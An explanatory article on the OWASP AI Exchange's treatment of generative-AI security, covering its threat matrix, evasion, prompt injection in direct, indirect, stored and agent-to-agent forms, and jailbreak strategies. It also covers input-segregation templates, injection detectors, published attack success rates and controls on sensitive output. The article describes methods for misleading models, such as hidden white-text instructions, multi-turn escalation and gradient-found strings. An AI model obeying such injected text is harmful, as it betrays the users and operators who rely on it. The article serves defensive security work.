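# How the OWASP AI Exchange treats generative AI, prompt injection and AI agents

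## The AI Exchange and the place of generative AI in its threat model

The OWASP AI Exchange is a free online guide to the security and privacy of artificial intelligence. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security. The Exchange lists attacks on AI systems and gives countermeasures, which it calls controls, for each one. It covers every kind of AI, from linear regression and hand-written rules to large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

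Rob van der Veer, chief AI officer at Software Improvement Group, started the project in October 2022 as the "AI security and privacy guide", and it became the OWASP AI Exchange a year later. In March 2025 OWASP gave flagship status to both the Exchange and its sister project, the GenAI Security Project, which covers only generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). The Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, in the copy of 28 August 2026, reports over 170 expert authors and over 300 pages. A snapshot from August 2025 gave 70 experts and 200 pages. The text is in the public domain, so anyone, including a standards committee, may reuse it without asking permission or giving credit.

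The editors change the text continuously, so any statement about it needs a date. Passages may also be older than the copy they appear in. The August 2026 copy still has a roadmap for a major update "before summer 2026" and a copyright section that gives April 2024 as its time of writing.

The editors say the Exchange represents a consensus on AI security. They point to their work on two formal standards and report contributing 70 pages to each. The finished one is ISO/IEC 27090, international guidance on security threats to AI systems, which ISO/IEC (2026) published on 14 October 2026. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a consultancy's commentary from the end of that month, counts at least a dozen threats in the standard, with about a page of advice on each. The 70-page figure therefore doesn't show how much of the Exchange's material the committee kept.

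The other, prEN 18282, will set cybersecurity specifications for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, and its last confirmed stage is a draft. The European standards bodies sent that draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), to their members for enquiry, a round of national comment and voting. The enquiry opened on 7 May 2026, according to ISS's *naSRPS EN 18282:2026* (2026), a Serbian catalogue entry, and the German body DIN (2026) took public comments until 15 July. The standard was not out by 30 July, when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented a quality-management standard as the first to support the Act. It could have followed quickly, because an AI standard with a positive enquiry may skip the final vote under the rule in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Its publication by December 2026 is unconfirmed.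 The standard matters to companies because, once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, the law presumes that systems built to it comply with the Act, according to JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's research centre.

### The threat map and the matrix

The Exchange covers only threats to assets specific to AI systems, such as training data, model parameters and prompts. It does not explain how to protect an ordinary user database, which many existing guides already cover.

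The August 2026 copy of the OWASP AI Exchange sorts attacks into three groups by where the attacker gets in. Development-time threats occur while engineers collect data and train or obtain the model. Input threats occur through ordinary use, when the attacker sends the deployed model an input and reads the output. Other runtime threats include all other attacks on a running system, such as intercepting prompts on their way to the model.

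A second sorting goes by what the attacker wants. To disclose is to get at secret data or a secret model. To deceive is to make the model behave in ways its owner does not want, and to disrupt is to stop it working properly. The editors split these goals into six impacts, each a kind of damage to a particular asset. The AI security matrix then combines the two sortings, so that every threat has an asset, an impact and an attack surface. The main threats fall into it like this:

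| Threat | Asset and impact | Goal | Attack surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (direct and indirect) | Model behaviour, integrity | Deceive | Input |
| Evasion | Model behaviour, integrity | Deceive | Input |
| Data poisoning | Model behaviour, integrity | Deceive | Development |
| Disclosure in output | Training data, confidentiality | Disclose | Input |
| Model exfiltration | Model, confidentiality | Disclose | Input |
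| Resource exhaustion | Model behaviour, availability | Disrupt | Input |
| Input data leak | Model input, confidentiality | Disclose | Other runtime |

Poisoning means tampering with training data so that the finished model misbehaves. It does the same kind of damage as prompt injection, but the attacker needs access at a different time, so it requires different controls. Model exfiltration means copying a model by collecting its answers to many queries and training a replica on them.

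Real attacks often chain several entries in the threat model. An attacker may steal a model from a development environment, experiment on the copy in private, and then send the finished attack to the live system. A defender who looks only at the last step sees a single input with no probing before it.

The matrix has no row for augmentation data, which the editors had added to the list of impacts by August 2026. Augmentation data is whatever a system adds to the user's input, such as hidden instructions or retrieved documents. Another row places generic development-environment threats on the runtime surface, which appears to be a mistake. The August 2025 snapshot described the matrix as showing all threats, while the newer copy says it shows only the key ones, which is more accurate.

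### Evasion, and how it differs from prompt injection

The 28 August 2026 copy of the OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* defines evasion as crafting input that misleads an AI system into doing its task incorrectly. The model fails on this input even though it does well on ordinary data. For example, small changes to a traffic sign can make a self-driving car misread it, and carefully chosen words can get spam past a filter. An untargeted attack is meant to produce any wrong answer, while a targeted attack is meant to produce a particular one, such as "gibbon" for a picture of a panda. With a yes-or-no classifier, the two are the same because there is only one wrong answer.

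An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate the change to make. The Exchange's example is the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues described in 2014:

p = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, l))

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values, l is its correct label, and θ is the model's parameters, which the attacker doesn't change. The cost function J is small when the model confidently gives the right label and grows as the model goes wrong. The gradient ∇ₓJ has one entry per pixel, which measures how fast the cost rises as that pixel's value increases. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, computes this gradient. Training uses the gradient with respect to θ to adjust the model and lower the cost, while the attack uses the gradient with respect to x to adjust the image and raise the cost. The sign function reduces each entry to its sign, +1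 or −1, and the small number ε sets how much each pixel changes. The result is the perturbation p, and the attacker gives the model x + p.

If three pixels have gradient entries 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, and ε is 0.01, then p is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01). To a first approximation, the loss rises by only 0.01 × (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.008. But a photograph can have hundreds of thousands of pixels, and each adds to the increase, so the total can grow large while no pixel changes by more than ε. Because each change is so small, a person may see no difference between the two pictures.

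An attacker who doesn't have the model's parameters can query the model to find which direction to change the input. If the system returns a confidence score, the attacker can estimate the slope from two queries at nearby points. If it returns only a label, each query reveals less. The attacker can also use a transfer attack, which means working out the perturbation on a similar model and trying it on the target, since models that do the same task tend to make similar mistakes.

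Prompt injection has the same place in the matrix as evasion. In evasion, the attacker supplies misleading data so that the model does its task badly, whereas in prompt injection the attacker supplies instructions that change the task. If an LLM screens posts for a public forum, rewording an insult until the filter passes it is evasion, and the OWASP AI Exchange gives a nearly identical example. Appending a line that tells the filter to approve the post is prompt injection.

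Some inputs are hard to classify as either evasion or prompt injection. Suppose an attacker uses a gradient search to find a meaningless string that makes a chatbot stop refusing requests. The string contains no instruction that a person could read, and the attacker found it with the mathematics of evasion. The Exchange would probably still call this direct prompt injection, because it uses that name for attempts to get offensive answers past a model's protections. The classification therefore depends partly on the attacker's purpose, although it is supposed to depend on the distinction between data and instructions.

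The distinction between evasion as crafted data and prompt injection as crafted instructions is fairly recent. In May 2024, the OWASP AI Exchange's *Threats through use* (the earlier name for input threats) defined evasion as input designed to make a machine learning model behave in an unwanted way. That definition also covers prompt injection. *Threats through use* acknowledged the overlap and explained that prompt injection had a separate name because people typically did not call crafted prompts evasion. The sharper wording appears in a copy of the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* stored in December 2025, though much of the other text in that copy matches the August snapshot.

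### What a rate limit can and cannot slow

The two attacks also differ in how much an attacker must experiment to carry them out. This affects the usefulness of rate limiting, a standard control in the Exchange that caps how often each user may query a model. In ordinary IT, rate limiting protects a server from overload, but here its main purpose is to slow down an attacker's experiments.

The August 2026 copy of the OWASP AI Exchange gives an example of rate limiting. At a limit of one query a minute, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about 167 hours, or roughly seven days, which may be long enough for monitoring to catch the attacker or for the attacker to give up. The editors estimate that evasion without knowledge of the model takes thousands of queries, so such a limit would slow that kind of attack.

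The rate limit delays other attacks on the same list much less. Adversarial patches, which are small visible changes such as a sticker, take tens of queries, so less than two hours. Prompt injection may take dozens to hundreds of tries, and 100 tries at one per minute take an hour and forty minutes. Often it takes no trial, because attackers can reuse prompts that already work on other systems. An instruction hidden in a web page needs to succeed only once. A transfer attack sends no search queries to the target, so the editors remove rate limits from the controls for it.

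A limit of one query a minute is also too strict for most public chatbots. At sixty a minute, the same 10,000 queries take under three hours. Even at one a minute, using ten accounts in parallel cuts the time from a week to about 17 hours, unless the operator also caps total use. The May 2024 entry on rate limits had no worked example, but it already included a warning that they do nothing against attacks that need few interactions.

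### Is generative AI "not that different"?

The Exchange's general position on LLMs is that, from a security point of view, generative AI is "not that different" from predictive AI, such as systems that score credit or detect fraud. Its reasons are that the threats and controls largely overlap, some risks are higher, some are lower, and only a few are specific to generative AI. This position changed little between the August 2025 and August 2026 copies.

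A table on the same page of the OWASP AI Exchange matches nine "particularities" of generative AI to entries in the 2026 LLM Top 10, the GenAI Security Project's list of the most severe risks for language models. The August 2025 snapshot matched the same nine to an older edition. Going by the editors' wording, the nine compare with other AI as follows.

| Particularity | Risk compared with other AI | Top 10 entry, August 2025 copy | Top 10 entry, August 2026 copy |
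|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Specific to generative AI | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive or licensed data in output | Higher | 2 | 2 |
| Data and model poisoning | Higher | 4 | 5 |
| Inaccuracy and too much trust in output | Higher | 6 and 9 | 3 and 7 |
| Input data leak | Higher | None | None |
| Manipulated pre-trained models | Higher | 3 | 4 |
| Model inversion and membership inference | Low to zero | None of its own | None of its own |
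| Injection attacks carried in output | New | 5 | 10 |
| Resource exhaustion | Higher cost | 10 | 6 |

The table supports three of the four premises. Six rows describe familiar problems that generative AI makes worse. Poisoning, for instance, is easier when the training data comes from the open internet, where an attacker can take over a lapsed domain and fill it with false material. One row describes a lower risk, that of attackers using queries to reconstruct training records or test whether someone's data was among them. Two rows describe risks that are new or specific to generative AI, though a list just above the table also calls sensitive data in output new, which would make three.

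We can test the premise about overlap with the matrix, but not with a table of differences. Of the matrix's 18 threat entries, only the two kinds of prompt injection are specific to generative models by definition. If we also exclude harmful code and sensitive data in output, 14 entries remain that a fraud detector could face, so the premise holds for threats.

It is weaker on controls. The editors acknowledge that data-science controls, such as adding noise to a training set, differ substantially between the two kinds of AI. A company that rents a ready-made LLM cannot retrain it on adversarial examples and has to rely on the supplier. Some of the shared controls, such as the rate limit, are also much less effective against the new threat.

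The argument's larger weakness is that it counts every category equally. The OWASP AI Exchange calls prompt injection, mostly in its indirect form, the key threat in most agentic systems, where a model's output can trigger actions. For a company deploying such a system, one new entry out of 18 may account for most of the danger. "Not that different" is good advice for a security team deciding whether to keep its existing methods, but it is a poor guide to which threats to address first.

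Standards writers also have to choose between putting threats under existing categories and adding new ones. The scope of prEN 18282, as ISS gives it, lists data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. It does not list prompt injection, which would have to be covered as an input designed to make the model err. ISO/IEC 27090 lists prompt injection separately, according to ISO27001security.

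The editors seem to have noticed some of this tension. In August 2025, the OWASP AI Exchange called prompt injection "a completely new threat" a few lines below the phrase "not that different". A year later, they had removed the claim that it was "completely new" but still listed prompt injection under the question of what is mainly new because of LLMs.

### A full catalogue or a list of ten

The OWASP AI Exchange aims at coverage, whereas its editors regard a top ten as a tool for raising awareness. Their best example is the exposure of confidential material in prompts, which the LLM Top 10 leaves out, so a team that checked only those ten entries would not be prompted to consider it. Companies now put large amounts of such material into prompts. A retrieval system may add more, in the editors' example text from every report a consultancy has ever written, and it will probably ignore who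 originally had the right to read those reports. All of this reaches an outside provider in readable form, because the model cannot process it otherwise. The provider may also keep it longer than expected, and the Exchange notes that a US court required OpenAI to retain logs for a time.

The omission is defensible. The Exchange itself notes that hosted office software poses the same problem, and that a vendor may protect data better than its customer would. Including a general cloud risk in a list of ten would also leave one less place for a risk specific to language models.

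The short list also has advantages. Few developers will read 300 pages before shipping a feature, and the Exchange directs readers who want quick awareness to the Top 10. A numbered list also ranks risks by priority, whereas the matrix gives resource exhaustion and prompt injection a cell each without marking either as worse. Between the two editions, excessive agency, which means giving a model more power than its task needs, rose from sixth place to third, while improper handling of output fell from fifth to tenth. A dated edition doesn't change, so a contract or an audit can refer to it. The Exchange instead narrows the list of threats through a risk analysis, a series of questions about a system that identifies which threats apply. This fits the particular case better than any general ranking but takes more work.

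The mapping between the Exchange and the 2026 Top 10 is incomplete in both directions. Entries 8 and 9 of the Top 10 appear in none of the nine rows, perhaps only because the Exchange covers them elsewhere.

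## Prompt injection and the controls on what a model reads

The 19 November 2026 copy of the OWASP AI Exchange divides prompt injection by who writes the instructions. In direct prompt injection, a user writes prompts that make the model behave in unwanted ways. In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts instructions, often hidden, into text that an application then inserts into a prompt.

### Who attacks and who is harmed

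The AI Exchange compares direct prompt injection to social engineering, in which an attacker talks a person into breaking a rule. The attacker needs no flaw in the program code, and might ask the model to play a role or appeal to its training to be helpful. The examples include a 2023 story about a Chevrolet chatbot, cited for statements that legally bind a company, and a 2024 story about the delivery company DPD, whose chatbot used offensive language.

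The OWASP AI Exchange's entry on direct injection also says that the attack affects only the attacker, who receives the output, unless several users share a context. This is true of other users' conversations, but the attack can still harm other people. DPD was embarrassed in its case, and another of the editors' examples is a request for police officers' home addresses, where the officers would be at risk.

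The AI Exchange compares indirect prompt injection to remote code execution, in which an outsider gets someone else's computer to run the outsider's commands. In its first example, a chat application answers questions about cars by fetching the web page for the relevant car and adding its text to the prompt. If an attacker has put invisible instructions on that page, the LLM receives them along with the product description, and the customer may get a false or offensive answer. The attacker doesn't need to use the chatbot to do this. In another example, a job applicant adds a line in white text on a white background that tells the screening model to invite them for an interview. The recruiter doesn't see the line, but the model reads it like any other text.

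The comparison has limits because a working code exploit usually runs the same way each time until someone patches the hole, whereas an injected instruction may work on one model and fail on the next. The damage also depends on what the application lets the model do. A chatbot gives a bad answer, but in another of the editors' examples, an agent might make a private coding project public. In their report on a large public competition in indirect injection, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) name emails, documents and code repositories as the outside material that exposes agents to it.

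### Jailbreaks, stored injection and spread between agents

A jailbreak is a prompt injection aimed at a model's safety training. The OWASP AI Exchange describes two strategies. One sets the model's aims against each other, such as being helpful and refusing dangerous requests. The other uses input, such as an unusual encoding, that the model can understand from its general training but that its safety training did not cover. Some direct injections are not jailbreaks. For instance, a user may extract a company's hidden system instructions without bypassing the supplier's rules on dangerous content.

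An attacker can also build up a jailbreak over a conversation, shifting the request a little with each message so that an agent that refused on turn one complies by turn ten. A filter that checks messages one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them, so the editors recommend tracking behaviour over the whole session. VentureBeat reports that when the testing company Promptfoo attacked OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the jailbreak success rate rose from a baseline of 4.3% to 78.5% in multi-turn scenarios.

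Stored injection is a kind of indirect injection in which the instructions stay in a database or shared document and reach the model in later sessions. Systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) are especially exposed, because they look up documents relevant to each question and add passages from them to the prompt. According to the OWASP AI Exchange's copy of 25 October 2026, the attacker only has to get a document into the collection and need not query the system. Deleting one bad answer doesn't end the attack, since the document is still there. The November copy therefore recommends logging an identifier and a hash (a digital fingerprint) for every passage the system retrieves, so that investigators can trace an injection to its source.

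Injection can also spread from agent to agent. In the editors' example, an attacker tricks an agent with few rights into asking a more powerful agent to act on its behalf. The request then arrives from inside the system, where developers may have set up fewer checks.

Most of these distinctions are new. The contents list of the August 2025 edition of the OWASP AI Exchange includes only direct and indirect injection. By 28 August 2026, the Exchange had a separate passage on agents that covered stored injection and injection that spreads between agents. By November, the editors had moved both under indirect injection.

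### Cases on the boundary

The OWASP AI Exchange classifies automated searches for prompts that get past safety training as prompt injection, so the meaningless string discussed earlier falls into that category. It also includes an ordinary-looking product photo whose pixels an attacker has adjusted to make the model respond with toxic language. The photo contains no words, so the classification must rest on its effect. The model insults the user, whereas an evasion attack would make it describe the picture incorrectly.

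Because of this choice, a team whose model reads images needs to consult the controls for both prompt injection and evasion. A detector that looks for suspicious sentences will find none in the photo. Adding noise or compressing the image might destroy the pattern, but the editors list that control, input distortion, under evasion, not prompt injection.

A shared context makes an injection harder to classify. Suppose several colleagues use one assistant with a common memory, and one of them tells it to give everyone a false account number for payments. The Exchange treats this as an exception within direct injection. But when a colleague later asks for the number, the application inserts the stored message into that colleague's prompt. The attacker is then a third party, which fits the definition of indirect injection. One of the main controls, marking untrusted text, applies only to indirect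 injection, so a developer who thinks of the attack as direct may leave the shared memory unmarked.

A user may copy text from a web page and unknowingly paste hidden instructions into a chatbot. This doesn't exactly fit the definition of direct injection, because the user isn't trying to fool the model, or that of indirect injection, because no application inserted the text. Indirect injection is the better label, since a third party wrote the instructions, but the application can't easily tell the pasted text from the user's own words.

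Agents and tools also exchange structured messages, with separate fields for items such as a recipient or a file path. An attacker may forge, replay or alter these messages. The OWASP AI Exchange did not list this threat in its copy of 13 May 2026, but by 28 August it had added an entry called "agent message structure manipulation". In one example, a malicious tool returns a correctly formatted message with the wrong recipient, and the program that coordinates the agents acts on it. The message contains no instruction for a filter to detect. The recommended controls include digital signatures, protection against replayed messages and strict format checks.

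A separate entry makes sense for messages forged by an impostor, because signatures can stop them. It helps less with the entry's example of a malicious tool, which can sign its own false message and pass the format check. Another example, a corrupted message that spreads from one LLM to the next, looks like ordinary indirect injection. The October copy of the OWASP AI Exchange also had no row for the entry's threat in its security matrix.

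### One channel for instructions and data

According to the OWASP AI Exchange, the underlying cause of indirect injection is that instructions and data share the prompt, with no equivalent of a parameterised database query. The comparison is with SQL injection, an old attack on websites. A site that looks up customers by name might build its database command by joining its own text to whatever the visitor types. A visitor who types SQL, the database's command language, can then change the command. In a parameterised query, the programmer instead sends the command with a placeholder for the name. The database works out the command's structure separately from the name, so nothing in the name can change the command.

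An LLM has no separate step that keeps instructions apart from data. The application joins its instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Any labels that separate the parts are tokens in the same sequence. Training can make a model tend to give instructions under one label more weight than those under another, but the software does not enforce this.

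The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the same diagnosis in December 2025, in David C's post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads developers to expect a complete fix. The post recommends thinking of an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a component that an attacker tricks into using rights the attacker doesn't have. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that with an LLM they can only make attacks less likely and less harmful, and that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of the technology.

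The Exchange and the NCSC post agree on the cause, and I see no good reply to their central point that, without an enforced boundary, nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore instructions in its data. But we can't infer from this how often models fail. People also receive instructions and information through the same channel, and a recruiter who noticed the hidden line in a job application would probably not obey it. David C writes only that it is "very possible" that prompt injection will never be fully mitigated, and we need measurements to learn how close models can get.

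### Model alignment

The Exchange has three controls that act on the model or on what it reads. One is model alignment, which the OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls* (copy of 22 November 2026) describes as an attempt to build good behaviour into the model. Suppliers do this in training by choosing the data, fine-tuning on examples of wanted behaviour and rewarding answers that people prefer. Companies that deploy the model add a system prompt, which gives it standing instructions before the user's messages.

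The main advantage of alignment is flexibility. It is hard to write a rule that covers every harmful request, but a model can learn a complicated boundary from many examples and apply it to wording that nobody anticipated. The OWASP AI Exchange also acknowledges two weaknesses. First, attackers can manipulate the model, and even without an attack it may retain or apply its training imperfectly. Second, ideas about what is unacceptable can change after training, and the company then has to rely on system prompts or outside controls. Because alignment is not guaranteed to work, the Exchange tells developers to combine it with deterministic mechanisms outside the model for high-risk or regulated uses.

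### Input and output handling

The second control consists of cleaning and checking text on its way into and out of the model. Several of the steps deal with disguised characters, because a filter that searches for a forbidden word can miss a version that looks the same to a person. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends these:

- Unicode normalisation converts variant forms of a character, such as full-width letters, to a standard form. The developer should also remove zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen.
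- Case-folding removes the difference between capitals and small letters. Ordinary lower-casing can fail here: on a computer with Turkish settings, a capital I becomes a dotless ı, so a filter looking for "ignore" misses the same word in capitals.
- Look-alike mapping replaces characters from other alphabets with the Latin letters they resemble. The Cyrillic а looks like the Latin a, and normalisation leaves it unchanged. The developer can also flag words that mix alphabets.

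The May copy of the OWASP AI Exchange had only the first of these steps. All three make word matching more reliable, but they can't help when the attacker uses different words. David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. The editors mention white text on a white background alongside invisible characters, but it needs separate treatment because its characters are ordinary and only the formatting hides them.

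For high-risk systems, the OWASP AI Exchange prefers to detect injections with a language model that judges what a text means. Such detectors add delay and cost, may require sending prompts to another company, and can themselves be fooled by crafted input. They also struggle with material that legitimately contains instructions, such as support tickets. False alarms are a serious problem when attacks are rare. Suppose one document in 10,000 carries an injection, and a detector catches 95% of injections but wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. It would flag about 100 harmless documents for each real attack, and staff would soon stop checking its alerts. Accuracy also differs between languages, so the OWASP AI Exchange tells developers to measure the miss rate in each language they support.

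With agents, the same checks have to cover what tools return. The developer strips known injection patterns from the result, checks it against the expected format, labels it by how trustworthy its source is, and looks for encodings that could leak data. It is best to do this as soon as the data arrives, before it passes through several components. Output that may become another model's input needs the same treatment. The editors state, however, that no detection method reliably finds every manipulative instruction.

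### Input segregation

Input segregation marks untrusted text and tells the model to treat it only as information. It is the nearest thing to a parameterised query that developers can build with a prompt. The template in the OWASP AI Exchange has three parts. The first gives the task, to summarise the untrusted data. The second tells the model to add nothing new, not to carry out instructions found in the input, and to ignore attempts to change its role. The third contains the data between two marks. Developers can also use a structured format, such as JSON or the model supplier's message format.

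David C cites work at Microsoft in which marking data made injection harder, and notes that even putting outside text between XML tags can help. The editors call marking a partial mitigation, because the model still reads the marked text and may not follow the instruction to ignore what is in it. Marking also does nothing against direct injection, where the attacker writes the top-level request.

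The advice above the template is to use marks that are hard to fake, but the template uses a double angle quotation mark («), which anyone can type. An attacker could put the same mark in a document to make the text after it appear to be outside the untrusted part. A long random mark, new for each request, would be harder to guess.

Summarising is also an easy case, because the model never has to obey a document to summarise it. If a user asks an agent to work through the to-do list in an email, the agent has to follow some of the instructions in the data. An order to ignore all of them would prevent it from doing the task, but without that order the model has to judge which instructions the user would want it to follow.

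### Measured success rates

The OWASP AI Exchange says that models "remain easy to mislead out of the box". It gives no figures, but model developers now publish some. The most detailed figures are for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) presented on 24 July. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Anthropic used an indirect injection benchmark developed with the security company Gray Swan and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The benchmark has 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating graphical interfaces, and 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly.

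The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a separate result for browser agents running in Anthropic's own software. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports figures that OpenAI added on 3 August for its GPT-5.6 models, including results for attacks written by GPT-Red, a model it built to find such weaknesses. For comparison, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers an older Gray Swan test with very strong attacks.

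| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older Gray Swan test | 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | New indirect benchmark | 0.5% after 1 attempt, 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | New indirect benchmark | 0.2% after 1 attempt, 2.0% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks by GPT-Red | About 0.05% |
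| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | OpenAI's indirect tests | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% on average |

Only rows from the same test are comparable. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the success rate after 15 attempts fell by almost two thirds. Opus 4.5's much higher figures come from different attacks, so the table doesn't show how much of the drop since then is due to better models. The two GPT-5.6 results also come from different tests, so although they fit the Exchange's view that indirect injection is the greater danger for agents, they don't prove that it is 75 times as likely to succeed.

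The averages also don't show how much the scenarios differ. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within 100 attempts about 99% of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99), but the measured figure was 63%. Attacks probably almost always failed in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others, so a company can't infer the risk to its own application from the average.

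On these numbers, "easy to mislead" no longer describes the best models when they face a single attack. It was a fair description of many models a year earlier, when attacks on rivals of Opus 4.5 succeeded up to 92% of the time in the older test, and companies that run older or cheaper models should still assume it applies. OpenAI says its later GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

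The August copy of the OWASP AI Exchange made the stronger claim that, with current architectures, prompt injection is "not solvable at the model layer alone". The browser result is the best evidence against this claim. But even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample, zero successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 2.3%. If agents read a malicious page 10,000 times and it worked as often as the average attack on Opus 5, they would still follow its instructions about 20 times. Attackers who adapt to a published defence have also generally defeated it, so a result against a fixed set of attacks does not guarantee protection against new ones. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

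I think the claim still holds if "solved" means a guarantee. Even without a guarantee, a failure rate this low may be good enough for a tool that only summarises public web pages, but it is not good enough for an agent that can move money. The editors had removed the sentence from the prompt injection section by November, but the OWASP AI Exchange still tells developers to assume that an injection can get past both alignment and filtering.

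## Sensitive data and harmful code in model output

If an injection can get past alignment and filtering, the next place to stop the damage is the model's output. Output can disclose a secret, such as a colleague's salary, to whoever reads it. It can also carry code that attacks the next program to process it, such as a web browser. OWASP's LLM Top 10 has an entry for each problem. *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* covers information such as personal and financial details, and *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers applications that pass a model's output to other software without checking it. The two problems need different controls, because a filter that detects salaries won't catch a malicious script, and a web page that makes scripts harmless will still display the salary.

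### Where disclosed data comes from

The 19 November 2026 copy of the OWASP AI Exchange says that sensitive output may come from the training set or from the model's input, which includes the user's messages, any documents the application retrieves and the system prompt. The underlying fault is that someone exposed the data to the model. An ordinary question may then disclose it, even without an attacker.

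A company that rents a model and trains nothing can still leak its retrieved documents through the model's output. It might conclude that this entry doesn't apply to it, because the heading above the entry and the security matrix both classify the harm as a breach of training data. But the risk analysis in the 25 October copy of the OWASP AI Exchange tells developers to treat augmentation data as if it were part of the training set.

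Training also doesn't preserve access rights. A file server checks each request against a list of permitted readers stored with the file, but the model parameters that training adjusts hold no such list. If a company fine-tunes one assistant on both product manuals and personnel files, anyone who can query the assistant may be able to extract information from both. The company can leave the personnel files out or train a separate model for the personnel department, but it can't restore the permissions after training. Data in the prompt is easier to control because the application decides what to include at each request.

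Developers sometimes put confidential material in the system prompt and tell the model not to reveal it. The OWASP AI Exchange considers this insufficient because a user can bypass the instruction with a direct prompt injection. Keeping passwords and access keys out of the system prompt is therefore safer. Based on the list in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the Exchange's comparison table is missing two 2026 Top 10 entries, "hidden context exposure" and "vector and embedding weaknesses".

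### Checking output for secrets

The main control specific to disclosure is sensitive output handling. Software scans each answer for material such as names, phone numbers, passwords and access tokens. It can mask the sensitive part, block the answer or stop the model partway through. Masking a phone number leaves the rest of the answer usable, while blocking is safer if the whole answer is about something confidential. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends intervening only when the detector's confidence is high enough, and otherwise logging the case with an alert, which helps investigators but doesn't prevent the user from seeing the data.

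Fixed patterns work well for detecting data with a regular form, such as card numbers. They miss paraphrases, and an attacker can ask the model to encode a password so that it no longer matches. A second language model can check the output's meaning instead, but it has the same drawbacks as the injection detectors described earlier. False alarms do more harm when a filter alters the output than when it only logs a match. For example, a filter that masks every long number could make an accounting assistant useless.

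Many chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a filter that checks each chunk of text separately will miss a phone number split across two chunks. If the filter adds the end of the previous chunk before checking, it finds the number, but the user already has the first half, and the log may still record a successful detection. The OWASP AI Exchange tells developers to hold text back until no match can extend into it. If the buffer holding this text fills up first, the system should stop the answer without releasing the text. The Exchange also gives a test: however the software splits an answer, the user should receive the same text as if the filter had checked it whole.

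A recitation check compares long strings in the output with an index of the training data, to catch passages the model has memorised. It misses short or reworded passages and anything outside the index. Usually only the model's supplier can run it on the original training data, because customers rarely have a copy. A match also doesn't prove a passage is secret, since a model may correctly quote a well-known speech.

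None of these checks can determine whether a reader has a right to the information. The same salary figure is a proper answer for a payroll clerk and a leak for most other employees, so that decision has to depend on who is asking.

### When retrieval ignores permissions

A RAG system stores each passage with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. It retrieves the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The October copy of the OWASP AI Exchange warns that this store rarely enforces the permissions of the source documents.

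Suppose an employee asks a company chatbot what is planned for the Leeds office. The indexing program had permission to read everything, so the chatbot's document store contains a board memo about closing that office. The memo is the best match for the question, and the chatbot summarises it for someone who couldn't have opened the file. The Exchange calls this a confused-deputy pattern, although the employee didn't attack anything. An output filter probably wouldn't catch the leak, because the summary would look like ordinary business prose.

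The remedy is to check the user's rights during retrieval, so that the memo never reaches the model. Unlike a system prompt, this check works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. *Artificial Intelligence Sensitive Information Disclosure*, from the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, similarly advises giving the LLM access only to what it needs and what the user may see. It also recommends logging who asked, which sources the system used and what it returned, and protecting those logs so that they don't become another leak.

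The check still has to use current permissions. If an administrator deletes a document or restricts access to it, its passages and embeddings may stay in the store, and a saved answer may still contain its text. Skipping the check when the permission service is down is also dangerous, because an attacker could cause the failure deliberately. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends that such systems fail closed, which means returning nothing. Checking only the asker's permissions is not enough if other people can see the answer. When a manager uses the assistant in a group chat, it should retrieve only material that everyone in the chat may read.

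An attacker can also steal the store directly. The 22 November copy of the OWASP AI Exchange's *Runtime conventional security threats* reports that researchers have recovered 50–70% of the words in sentences from their embeddings, and have reconstructed up to 92% of short inputs exactly. Retrieval systems usually store longer passages, which may be harder to recover in full, but these rates are high enough that a leak of embeddings alone is still serious. Adding noise to the embeddings makes recovery harder but search less accurate. The editors therefore advise protecting the store and its backups as carefully as the original documents. They add that the theft of embeddings may affect whether a company has to report a breach under European data protection law.

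### Is inference from training data a "low to zero" risk?

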